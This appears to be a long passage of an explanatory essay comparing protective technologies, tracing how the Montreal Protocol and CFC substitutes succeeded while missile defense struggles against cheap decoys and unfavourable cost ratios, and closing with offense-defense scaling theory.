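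Most of the chlorine is normally bound in compounds that do not attack ozone. Ozone loss is greatest over Antarctica because a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air there in winter, and clouds form in that air. Reactions on the cloud particles release the chlorine, and spring sunlight then sets off rapid ozone destruction. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, notes that bromine from other man-made chemicals also contributes.

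With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. It causes skin cancer and cataracts, and it can damage crops and the plankton that feed ocean life. Clothing can protect people's skin, but farmers have no similar way to protect their fields. The damage is also slow to reverse. CFC-12, the main refrigerant, lasts about 100 years on average, so if all emissions stopped today, about 61 percent would still be in the air after 50 years (*e*<sup>−50/100</sup> ≈ 0.61).

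### From a hypothesis to a treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They based this on known chemistry, before anyone had observed a loss. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, and in 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use and were the easiest product to change. Propane and butane were cheaper propellants, though flammable, and pumps and roll-on sticks needed no propellant.

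CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration and foam. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, began looking for alternatives after 1974. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency raised the possibility of limiting the remaining uses, but the Reagan administration did not pursue this, and DuPont mostly stopped its search. The best candidates would have cost several times as much as CFCs, and without regulation customers had no reason to pay more. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses of CFCs had offset most of the reduction from spray cans.

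In May 1985 three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their Halley station had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to about 200. One hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 1 millimeter thick at sea-level pressure. No model had predicted such a large loss, and scientists disagreed about the cause. In 1986, with treaty negotiations approaching, DuPont said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also resumed its research.

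Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It froze the production and consumption of CFCs and required developed countries to halve both by the end of the 1990s. It also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. Within weeks of the protocol's adoption, scientists using research aircraft reported strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

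Governments then tightened the treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. The 1990 agreement also created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries help poorer ones pay for the switch. These changes were essential because under the original 1987 terms, chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising.

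### What replaced CFCs

| Use | Before | First replacements | Later replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | CFC-11, CFC-12 | propane, butane, pumps | the same |
| Car air conditioners | CFC-12 | HFC-134a | HFO-1234yf |
| Household refrigerators | CFC-12 | HFC-134a, isobutane | mostly isobutane |
| Insulating foam | CFC-11 | HCFC-141b, cyclopentane | cyclopentane, HFCs, HFOs |
| Cleaning electronics | CFC-113 | water, other solvents, solder that needs no cleaning | the same |

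Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still contain chlorine, but their hydrogen makes most of the gas break down before it reaches the stratosphere. Governments accepted HCFCs as a temporary measure and later scheduled their phase-out too. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine. Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), a newer group, break down within days or weeks.

Several of these substitutes were existing, ordinary materials. HFC-134a was a known molecule, but nobody made it in bulk in 1987. Producers had to develop a manufacturing process, test its toxicity, and find new lubricants, because the oil in existing compressors did not mix with it. Companies in several countries shared the cost of toxicity tests from 1988, and commercial production began around 1990.

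### Did the substitutes or the regulation come first?

One common explanation of the treaty's success is that industry already had substitutes, so governments gave up little by banning CFCs. Another is that companies developed the substitutes because they expected regulation. The order of events supports the first explanation for spray cans and the second for most other uses. DuPont's research on substitutes began after the 1974 warning, faded when the threat of wider limits receded, and resumed when a treaty looked likely.

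*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) uses data on research and invention to dispute the idea that substitutes for CFCs were readily available. It finds that the Montreal Protocol increased scientific work and innovation on them. Dugoua compared molecules that could replace CFCs with molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone, which removes trends that affected the whole chemical industry. Suppose yearly patents on substitutes rose from 100 to 300 after the treaty, while patents on the comparison molecules rose from 100 to 150. The estimated effect of the treaty would be the increase of 200 minus the comparison group's increase of 50, or 150 patents a year.

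This is good evidence that companies and scientists responded to the new rules. But the discovery of the ozone hole came only two years before the treaty, so some of the extra research may have been a response to the hole, or to the expectation that governments would act on it. The comparison also doesn't measure how much of the new research produced something a refrigerator maker could use.

The first explanation is still partly true. Negotiators learned from DuPont's 1986 statement that substitutes were feasible, and DuPont could expect to profit from selling these more expensive chemicals once CFCs were banned. CFCs brought in only a small share of its revenue. The treaty might have been much harder to agree on if DuPont, the largest producer, had depended on CFCs or had seen no alternative.

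Regulation and the development of substitutes therefore encouraged each other. Cheap substitutes made the first bans easy. Companies developed the more difficult substitutes because they expected regulation, and their progress made it easier for governments to replace a 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out. In 1987, governments needed good reason to expect that substitutes would follow, but they did not need finished products.

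### A world without the treaty

*What would have happened to the ozone layer...?* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) simulated an atmosphere in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3 percent a year without limit. The model calculated chemistry, sunlight and winds together, so a change in one could affect the others. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Large losses near the poles lasted all year. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, ozone held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the kind of reactions that cause the Antarctic hole.

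The simulated loss of 67 percent would leave a global average of roughly 100 Dobson units. That is close to the 105 units NOAA scientists measured over the South Pole in October 2026, the lowest value there that year. In Newman and colleagues' model, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled in northern mid-latitude summers by 2060.

Later simulations reached similar conclusions. A team led by Martyn Chipperfield of the University of Leeds calculated in 2015 that without the treaty the Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013. In 2021 Paul Young of Lancaster University and colleagues estimated that without it, ultraviolet damage to plants would have reduced the carbon they absorb, adding 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming by the end of the century. That estimate depends on how strongly ultraviolet light slows plant growth, which is uncertain.

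In these models, nobody ever reacts to the ozone loss, so they are a poor measure of what the treaty alone achieved. Production growing by 3 percent a year increases about twelvefold between 1980 and 2065. Governments would almost certainly have intervened before then, since the Antarctic hole was already visible in 1985. A more realistic alternative is a treaty that came ten or twenty years later. With 3 percent growth, yearly production would have been 34 percent higher after ten years and 81 percent higher after twenty, and much of the extra gas would have stayed in the air for the rest of the century. The treaty clearly prevented serious harm, but how close the world came to a catastrophe depends on how late governments would otherwise have acted.

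### How far the ozone layer has recovered

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the amount before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

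The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year to be a reliable sign of this trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and reports that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometers larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* lists wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle among the other influences.

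Gaps in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. Negotiators exempted ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials because they expected only 0.5 percent to escape and production to decline. But this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to a 2026 study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The treaty also does not cover dichloromethane, a short-lived solvent. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* found that Chinese emissions rose from 231,000 tons in 2011 to 628,000 in 2019. If global emissions stayed at their 2019 level, Antarctic ozone would recover about five years later than it would with no dichloromethane emissions.

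### The illegal CFC-11

The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, but scientists can check the reports by measuring how much of a chemical is in the atmosphere. They calculate emissions by taking the amount that natural processes destroy each year and subtracting the fall in the atmospheric total. Suppose natural processes destroy 100,000 tons of CFC-11 a year. If the total falls by 45,000 tons in one year, emissions must have been 55,000 tons. If it falls by only 32,000 tons the next year, emissions have risen to 68,000 tons.

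In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere was declining more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but an increase that large pointed to new production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, soon found foam factories in China that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

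Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan then helped scientists trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rest remained unexplained, partly because few stations were close enough to other possible sources. China inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants. By 2019, emissions had fallen in eastern China and returned to about their earlier level globally. The timing suggests that exposing the emissions and enforcing the law helped reduce them.

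Dhomse, Feng and colleagues (2019) found in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* that a few years of illegal production make little difference to the recovery, but the effect grows the longer production continues. Detecting the emissions took about six years in this case and could take longer next time. WMO warns that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions, especially the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

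### Substitutes that warm the climate

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the planet about 1,430 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. The figure for CFC-12, which HFC-134a replaced, is about 10,900, so the switch helped the climate as well as the ozone layer. The problem was that by 2016 HFC use was rising by 10 to 15 percent a year, as HFCs replaced older chemicals and more people bought air conditioners.

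In October 2016, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase down HFCs. Under the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), developed countries are to cut production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036, most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045, and the remaining ones by 85 percent by 2047. Without the amendment, yearly HFC emissions would have risen from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. The 2022 assessment estimated that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

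This time substitutes already existed for many uses, but regulation had encouraged the development of some of them too. In 2006 the European Union adopted a rule that would bar HFC-134a from the air conditioners of new car models. To meet this rule, Honeywell and DuPont then developed HFO-1234yf, which has almost no direct warming effect.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and by October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Inhalers and some aircraft fire extinguishers are still hard to convert. Richer countries still pay for part of the change in poorer ones. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, slightly more than half of it in new contributions.

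Measurements also show more HFC-23 in the air than countries' reports can explain. HFC-23 is a very potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making HCFC-22. HFO-1234yf, one of the newest refrigerants, breaks down into trifluoroacetic acid, which rain carries into lakes and soil, where it hardly degrades. Regulators are still debating how harmful the acid could become as it builds up.

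## A contrasting case: missile defense

Missile defense systems try to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. They are a defensive technology, like asteroid surveys, but have received far more money. The United States has spent over $500 billion on them in 70 years, mostly to stop long-range nuclear missiles, according to ACDIS (2026), an arms control program at the University of Illinois. Experts still disagree about whether these systems have made nuclear war more or less likely. The main difficulty is that opponents can change their missiles to get past the defense.

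### Hitting a warhead in space

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a report by a panel of physicists and engineers, describes three chances to stop it:

- In the boost phase, the engines burn for three to five minutes. The missile is bright and hasn't released its warhead, but an interceptor on land, at sea or in the air typically has to start within about 500 kilometers of the point of impact.
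- In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes.
- In the terminal phase, it falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. Interceptors have to be near the target, so each site protects only a small area.

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), the only system that now defends the continental United States against ICBMs, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Satellites and radars detect the launch and track the missile. A rocket then carries a 1.4-meter-long "kill vehicle" toward the warhead's path, and the vehicle steers itself into the warhead. Its infrared sensor detects the target about a minute before impact, but the target appears only as a point of light until the last few seconds.

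Space has no air to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. An attacker can release many balloons and hide the warhead inside one of them. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only in about the last ten seconds of flight. An attacker can also cheaply put several warheads on one missile, each of which becomes a separate target, or could explode a nuclear weapon in space to blind the radars.

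Good decoys take some skill to make, and a country may have to test them in flight, where others can watch. But American intelligence agencies judged in 1999 that new missile powers would probably have simple decoys by the time they tested an ICBM.

### Five interceptors for every object

Suppose each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. If the defender fires five at a warhead, the chance that all five miss is 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3 percent, so they stop the warhead about 97 percent of the time. If the defender can't tell a decoy from a warhead, it has to fire five interceptors at the decoy too.

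| Attack | Interceptors needed | Chance of stopping every warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 warhead | 5 | 97 percent |
| 1 warhead and 9 decoys | 50 | 97 percent |
| 10 warheads | 50 | 73 percent |
| 10 warheads, each with 9 decoys | 500 | 73 percent |

The values in the last column fall because the defense has to succeed ten times in a row (0.97<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.73). One warhead with nine good decoys would require more interceptors than GMD has.

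The 50 percent figure is close to GMD's record of 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999. Those tests were easier than intercepting missiles in a war would be. Crews followed a script, any decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the target, and in every successful test the sun lit the target against a dark sky. Only two tests used targets with the range of an ICBM, and none involved several attacking missiles at once.

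Assuming that interceptors fail independently is also optimistic. If there is a 10 percent chance that they all share a fatal flaw or all chase the same decoy, adding more interceptors cannot raise the chance of success above 90 percent.

### Cheaper at the margin

In February 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, set three conditions for deploying missile defenses. The defenses had to be feasible, survivable (able to withstand an attack on the defense itself) and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). The third condition meant that adding to the defense had to cost less than the additional offense needed to overcome it. Otherwise an opponent could cancel out each improvement for less than the defender had spent.

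GMD fails this test badly. Its interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing five at one missile costs about $350 million. The American Physical Society estimates that one more ICBM costs about $20 million, based on an American model. The defender therefore spends about 17 times as much as the attacker, plus another $350 million for every decoy balloon it mistakes for a warhead.

In a memo that the State Department later published, one of Reagan's officials warned against "a simple comparison of U.S. interceptor vs. Soviet warhead costs" but thought that dropping the criterion would severely damage the program politically. Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued in 1985 that Soviet countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics said, and that new technology would change the costs.

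An unfavorable cost ratio also matters less against a poor opponent. The American economy is roughly a thousand times as large as North Korea's, so the United States could spend 17 times as much per warhead as North Korea and still keep up, but it could not do this against Russia or China.

### The treaty that limited defenses

In the 1960s both superpowers developed interceptors that carried nuclear warheads, so that even a near miss could destroy an incoming warhead. The Soviet Union built a system around Moscow. The United States planned one called Sentinel, then replaced it with Safeguard, which was meant mainly to protect missile silos. In 1970 the United States also began deploying missiles with three warheads each, partly to make sure they could get past Soviet defenses. The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple warheads a few years later.

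The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site. The reasoning was that neither country would attack if it was certain to suffer devastating retaliation, and that an effective shield could remove that certainty and make an attack tempting. Many Americans found this perverse. A 1980s text in the Reagan Library's files asks why a government would promise to keep its people "naked before the threat of nuclear destruction."

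Safeguard's only site, in North Dakota, closed within months of becoming fully operational in 1975. But limiting defenses did not stop the arsenals from growing. Each side eventually had more than 10,000 strategic warheads, because putting multiple warheads on each missile was also a cheap way to threaten more targets. The buildup might have been even larger without the treaty, but nobody can say by how much.

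### Star Wars as a bargaining chip

In March 1983 Reagan called for defenses that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), became known as Star Wars because many of its proposed weapons would operate in space. It had cost about $30 billion by 1993, and it never produced the shield Reagan had described. Two of its former directors defended the spending as a good investment in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023).

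SDI may have been more useful in negotiations. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, argues in its chapter *The Strategic Concept* that his effort to connect Reagan's vision to a gradual shift from offense to defense helped produce the arms control advances of 1985 to 1988. The Soviet Union clearly wanted to stop the program, which probably gave the United States some leverage. But at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, a much larger agreement collapsed because Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles became possible after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped making it conditional on limits to SDI. Gorbachev also had economic and political reasons to want cuts.

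### Withdrawal and a rushed system

In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, citing possible missile attacks by North Korea, Iran and Iraq. To meet Bush's 2004 deadline for a working system, the Pentagon exempted GMD from its usual rule of testing weapons before buying them and installed most of the interceptors before their design had passed an intercept test. Engineers have since made seven major attempts to fix the kill vehicle.

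A replacement interceptor is in development, and each one is estimated to cost more than half a billion dollars. It will carry several kill vehicles, which helps against decoys only by letting the defender hit more objects. Motor problems had delayed it by 18 months, according to *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026).

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger system, now called Golden Dome. Its most ambitious part is a fleet of orbiting interceptors that would hit missiles during the boost phase, before they could release decoys. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so at any given moment most of them are too far away to reach a missile in time. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one of North Korea's liquid-fueled ICBMs would take at least 400 interceptors, and stopping ten launched together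 about 4,000. Solid-fueled missiles burn out sooner, so stopping ten of them would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 36,000 if commanders had 30 seconds to decide whether to fire.

Trump first put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion, and the Pentagon now says $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that reaches $3.6 trillion.

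These figures are for different systems. The Pentagon has not published its design, so CBO priced one that would meet the goals in Trump's order. The Pentagon's figure also covers only about ten years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, rejects CBO's estimate. The real system may be much smaller than the order implies. At a Senate hearing in September, Senator Angus King concluded that nationwide coverage was "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*).

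About 60 percent of CBO's total is for the orbiting interceptors. *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) explains that CBO assumed 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched at nearly the same time. Thin air at their low altitude slows the satellites, so each lasts only five years. The country would have to buy the fleet four times over 20 years, which comes to 4 × 7,800 × $22 million ≈ $690 billion. Development and other costs bring the interceptors' total to about $720 billion, or $72 billion for each of the ten missiles.

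If the fleet has to grow in proportion to the attack, an eleventh missile would cost the attacker about $20 million and the defender about 3,600 times as much. The American Physical Society, which counted only the first deployment, put the ratio at about 1,000. Heritage was right that costs can change, since commercial launch prices have fallen by a factor of 20. But even if the cost of the whole system fell by the same factor, the defender would still pay at least 50 times as much as the attacker.

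Golden Dome has had little testing. Its first two large tests, one in June 2026, checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Space Force hopes to test an orbiting interceptor in 2028. China appears to have tested one first, in October 2026, when one of its satellites fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to The Straits Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It is unclear whether the projectile hit. American officials worry that such a weapon could also destroy satellites.

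### Can a shield make war more likely?

Critics argue that even a weak defense can tempt its owner to strike first. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and its rival can intercept 40. If the country attacks with everything, 260 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 90 percent of the warheads, only 30 remain, and the same defense might stop them all. A country that fears this may build more weapons. It may also prepare to launch as soon as it detects an attack, which raises the risk that a false alarm starts a war.

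A missile defense doesn't have to work well to start an arms race, and the race can begin long before the defense protects anyone. New weapons take a decade or more to develop, so planners have to guess what a rival's defense will look like in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst.

Some evidence suggests that this has happened. The day after the American withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia renounced START II, a treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, though it had never come into force. President Vladimir Putin later announced several weapons designed to get around American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. China has built hundreds of new missile silos, and the Pentagon reports that China's military cites missile defense as a reason to develop decoys, multiple warheads and maneuvering weapons.

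But the American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years after 2002, and China has other reasons to expand its own, such as its rivalry with the United States over Taiwan. Missile defense has more clearly influenced the kinds of weapons Russia and China have developed than the number they have built.

Supporters reply that a defense can also prevent war. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that missile defense deters attacks and gives leaders time and options in a crisis. An attacker planning to fire one or two missiles can't be sure that any will get through, and firing more would invite a larger response. A president who expects to stop a single North Korean missile may feel less pressure to destroy it on the ground. However, the same confidence could make a president more willing to start a conflict, a form of risk compensation.

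### Small attacks and large ones

The case for missile defense is strongest against one or a few simple missiles. The Pentagon's testing office says that GMD has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. But the American Physical Society expects GMD to remain unreliable for 15 years against anything but the simplest attacks. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first version of the society's report, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

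The two judgments are closer than they sound, since both allow some chance of stopping a crude attack. If interceptors fail independently, five of them would stop a lone warhead 98 percent of the time at GMD's test success rate of 55 percent, and 67 percent of the time if each one's real chance of a hit were only 20 percent. That would usefully reduce the harm from a small attack, though it may not justify the cost or the reaction from Russia and China.

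Protection against accidents is more limited. Coded locks can make an unauthorized launch less likely, and a defense might stop a missile that somebody launched anyway. But a single large Russian missile can carry ten warheads, and stopping them would require 50 interceptors even without decoys.

Defenses against shorter-range missiles have a better record in combat. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel. About half failed on their own, and Israel and its partners intercepted an estimated 60 to 80 percent of the rest. This was a success because the missiles carried conventional explosives and those that got through did little damage. The same interception rate against ten nuclear warheads would let two to four through. ICBM warheads also travel more than twice as fast as these missiles, and GMD has to find them in space, where light decoys work.

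The tests and the arithmetic give little reason to expect that missile defense could stop a large attack. The New START treaty of 2010 limited Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Firing five interceptors at each would take 7,750 interceptors and cost more than $540 billion, and on average about 48 warheads would still get through. This assumes that Russia used no decoys and built no more missiles in response. CBO also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the $1.2 trillion system it assessed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ missile defense plan could cost $1.2 trillion* (2026).

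## What the successful cases share and where they differ

Money alone does not explain which protective technologies worked. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Strategic Defense Initiative without building a missile shield. NASA spent about $1 million on its asteroid search in 1997, and by 2011 astronomers had found more than 90 percent of the largest near-Earth asteroids.

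The six apparent successes also differ in how much they achieved. The evidence is strongest for vaccines, CFC substitutes and asteroid surveys, and weaker for coded locks. It is weakest for test monitoring and pathogen surveillance, which mainly supply information that governments may or may not use.

The table compares the seven cases on seven conditions that might explain these results. The entries are judgments, and "partly" covers a wide range.

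| Case | Can the danger adapt? | Measurable goal | Other benefit to the adopter | Early public money | Institution able to act | Safe to share with rivals | Enough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test monitoring | at high cost | yes | earthquake science | yes | partly | yes | partly |
| Coded locks | at high cost | partly | freedom to move weapons | yes | yes, but slow | simple locks only | yes |
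| Asteroid surveys | no | yes | little | yes, small sums | partly | yes | yes, except for some comets |
| Vaccine platforms | viruses evolve; attackers could choose | yes | sales | yes | mainly in rich countries | mostly | partly |
| Pathogen surveillance | viruses evolve; governments may hide outbreaks | partly | often a loss | yes, but irregular | in some countries | mostly | often not |
| CFC substitutes | no, but producers can cheat | yes | profits or lower costs for some | little | yes | yes | barely |
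| Missile defense | cheaply | partly | bargaining power | yes, very large sums | yes | no | yes |

### Conditions that help

Early public funding was neither necessary nor sufficient for success. Missile defense had plenty of it, while chemical companies paid for much of the research on CFC substitutes because they expected regulation to create a market. Public funding matters most when nobody will buy the protection before an emergency, as with vaccines for rare viruses. NASA missed its goal for finding 140-meter asteroids after Congress provided no new money, which suggests that funding can make a difference. But these asteroids are also fainter and far more numerous than the 1-kilometer ones, so money was not the only obstacle.

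A measurable goal helps outsiders check progress, but coded locks spread without one. Officials could count the locks, but there is no public measure of how well a lock resists a skilled thief. Counting can also mislead, as when Minuteman missiles had locks for years while their crews kept the dials at zero. Missile defense has a success rate, but the tests were easier than a real attack would be. Sandberg, drawing on Sarewitz and Nelson, argues that technological fixes work best when people can judge the results by criteria that few dispute. People can judge the amount of CFCs in the air this way, but not a missile shield's effect on the risk of war.

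A separate benefit to the adopter matters more when many people have to cooperate. One country can search the sky for everyone, so asteroid surveys could succeed even though NASA gained little from them. But if a protection needs 20 countries, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12 percent. Profits, subsidies or trade rules can raise that chance. When a protection would hurt those who adopt it, they may avoid it, as with the Texas farmers who had reason not to test their cows for bird flu.

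How far a protection spreads depends on whether it is safe to share, but it can work at home without being shared. The United States kept its complex locks from China and Pakistan, and the locks still protected American weapons. Rivals can also feel threatened when a country adopts a technology for itself. Russia and China developed weapons to get past American missile defenses, but none of the six successes provoked a comparable response.

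### Conditions that look necessary

A protection needs enough time for people to develop, adopt and use it before the worst harm occurs. It is easy to underestimate how long adoption takes. Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, and some weapons there did not get them until about 1976. The order in which technologies arrive can be a matter of luck. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. But time alone is not enough, as 70 years of work on missile defense show.

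Someone must also be able and willing to act. In January 2020 many governments had the same warning about COVID-19, but few used it. Israel's government did act when poliovirus turned up in sewage. Action does not always depend on formal rules. American consumers began to give up CFC spray cans before the government banned them, and governments can respond to a suspected nuclear test even though the 1996 treaty is not in force.

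One of Sandberg's criteria is that a technology should itself carry out most of the steps between the problem and its solution. A lock blocks an unauthorized user, and a refrigerator with a safer coolant releases no CFCs, without officials having to act each time. Detectors have the most trouble meeting this criterion, because a telescope that spots an asteroid or a sewage test that finds a virus prevents no harm until someone responds.

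Missile defense differs most clearly from the other cases in how easily an opponent can adapt to it. Asteroids do not adapt. Viruses evolve, but they do not plan, and manufacturers can update a vaccine. Coded locks and test monitoring do face human opponents, but a thief may get only a few guesses before the weapon disables itself, and a country hiding a nuclear test has to dig a large cavity without knowing how well it will work. A missile attacker can add cheap decoy balloons. So a protection can succeed against an adaptive adversary if it is hard to get around. One contrasting case would be weak evidence for this, but there is also a well-developed theory of why it should be true.

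### Why the balance changes with scale

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out an influential version of the theory in 1978. He separated the question of how much a country must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack from the question of whether it is better to strike first or wait. The first mainly affects arms races, and the second mainly affects crises.

Suppose two rival countries can each offset a dollar of the other's new forces for 50 cents. If one spends $100 million on new forces, the other can offset them with $50 million, which the first could offset with $25 million. The race soon dies out. If offsetting a dollar costs two dollars instead, the responses grow to $200 million and then $400 million.

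Jervis also asked whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that relies on forts can protect itself without frightening its neighbors, because forts can't be used to invade. Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction. Missile defenses that protect one side's cities become offensive because they threaten the other side's ability to retaliate, so they can provoke a rival in a way that a vaccine normally does not.

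Jervis's first question seems to have a single answer for each kind of conflict, but the answer can depend on how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this effect using software flaws as one of their examples. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them at random, and a defender independently finds and fixes *D*. The expected number that the attacker can use is

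usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

With ten flaws, the results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Usable flaws if the attacker finds the same number | Usable flaws if the attacker finds twice as many, up to ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two are unlikely to find the same ones. Later the defender benefits, because few flaws are left to exploit. Once the defender has found them all, even an attacker who searches twice as hard has nothing to exploit.

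The example assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the defender fixes every flaw it finds. In practice, the defender has to find and fix flaws faster than programmers create them. But if both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender.

A ground invasion can follow the same pattern. In a simple example, a border has ten crossing points, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength to break through at any of them. If each army has only enough troops to fill two points, the attacker can break through by concentrating on two, because the defender has to spread its troops over all ten. If each army can fill five points, the defender can hold all ten at half strength, and the attacker cannot break through anywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that France might have done better in 1940 if both sides had twice the resources, since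 cost was one reason France's border fortifications did not cover the Belgian frontier.

When both sides spend heavily, defense wins if three conditions hold: fully protecting a weak point stops attacks there, the defender can protect every weak point, and an attack that fails at every weak point fails altogether. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the second condition, because large numbers of interceptors would get in each other's way. They analyze a warship under missile attack. If the ship fires two interceptors at every missile and each has a 50 percent chance of hitting, then on average 2.5 missiles out of 10 get through, or 25 out of 100. Doubling both arsenals doubles the damage, so more spending on both sides never starts to help the defender.

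The same reasoning helps explain some of the other cases. Large asteroids are few enough for astronomers to find nearly all of them. A country has a limited number of nuclear weapons and can lock each one, but locking nine out of ten may achieve little if a thief can choose the unlocked one. There are far too many possible viruses to prepare for individually, so defenders need measures that work against many at once, such as protective equipment.

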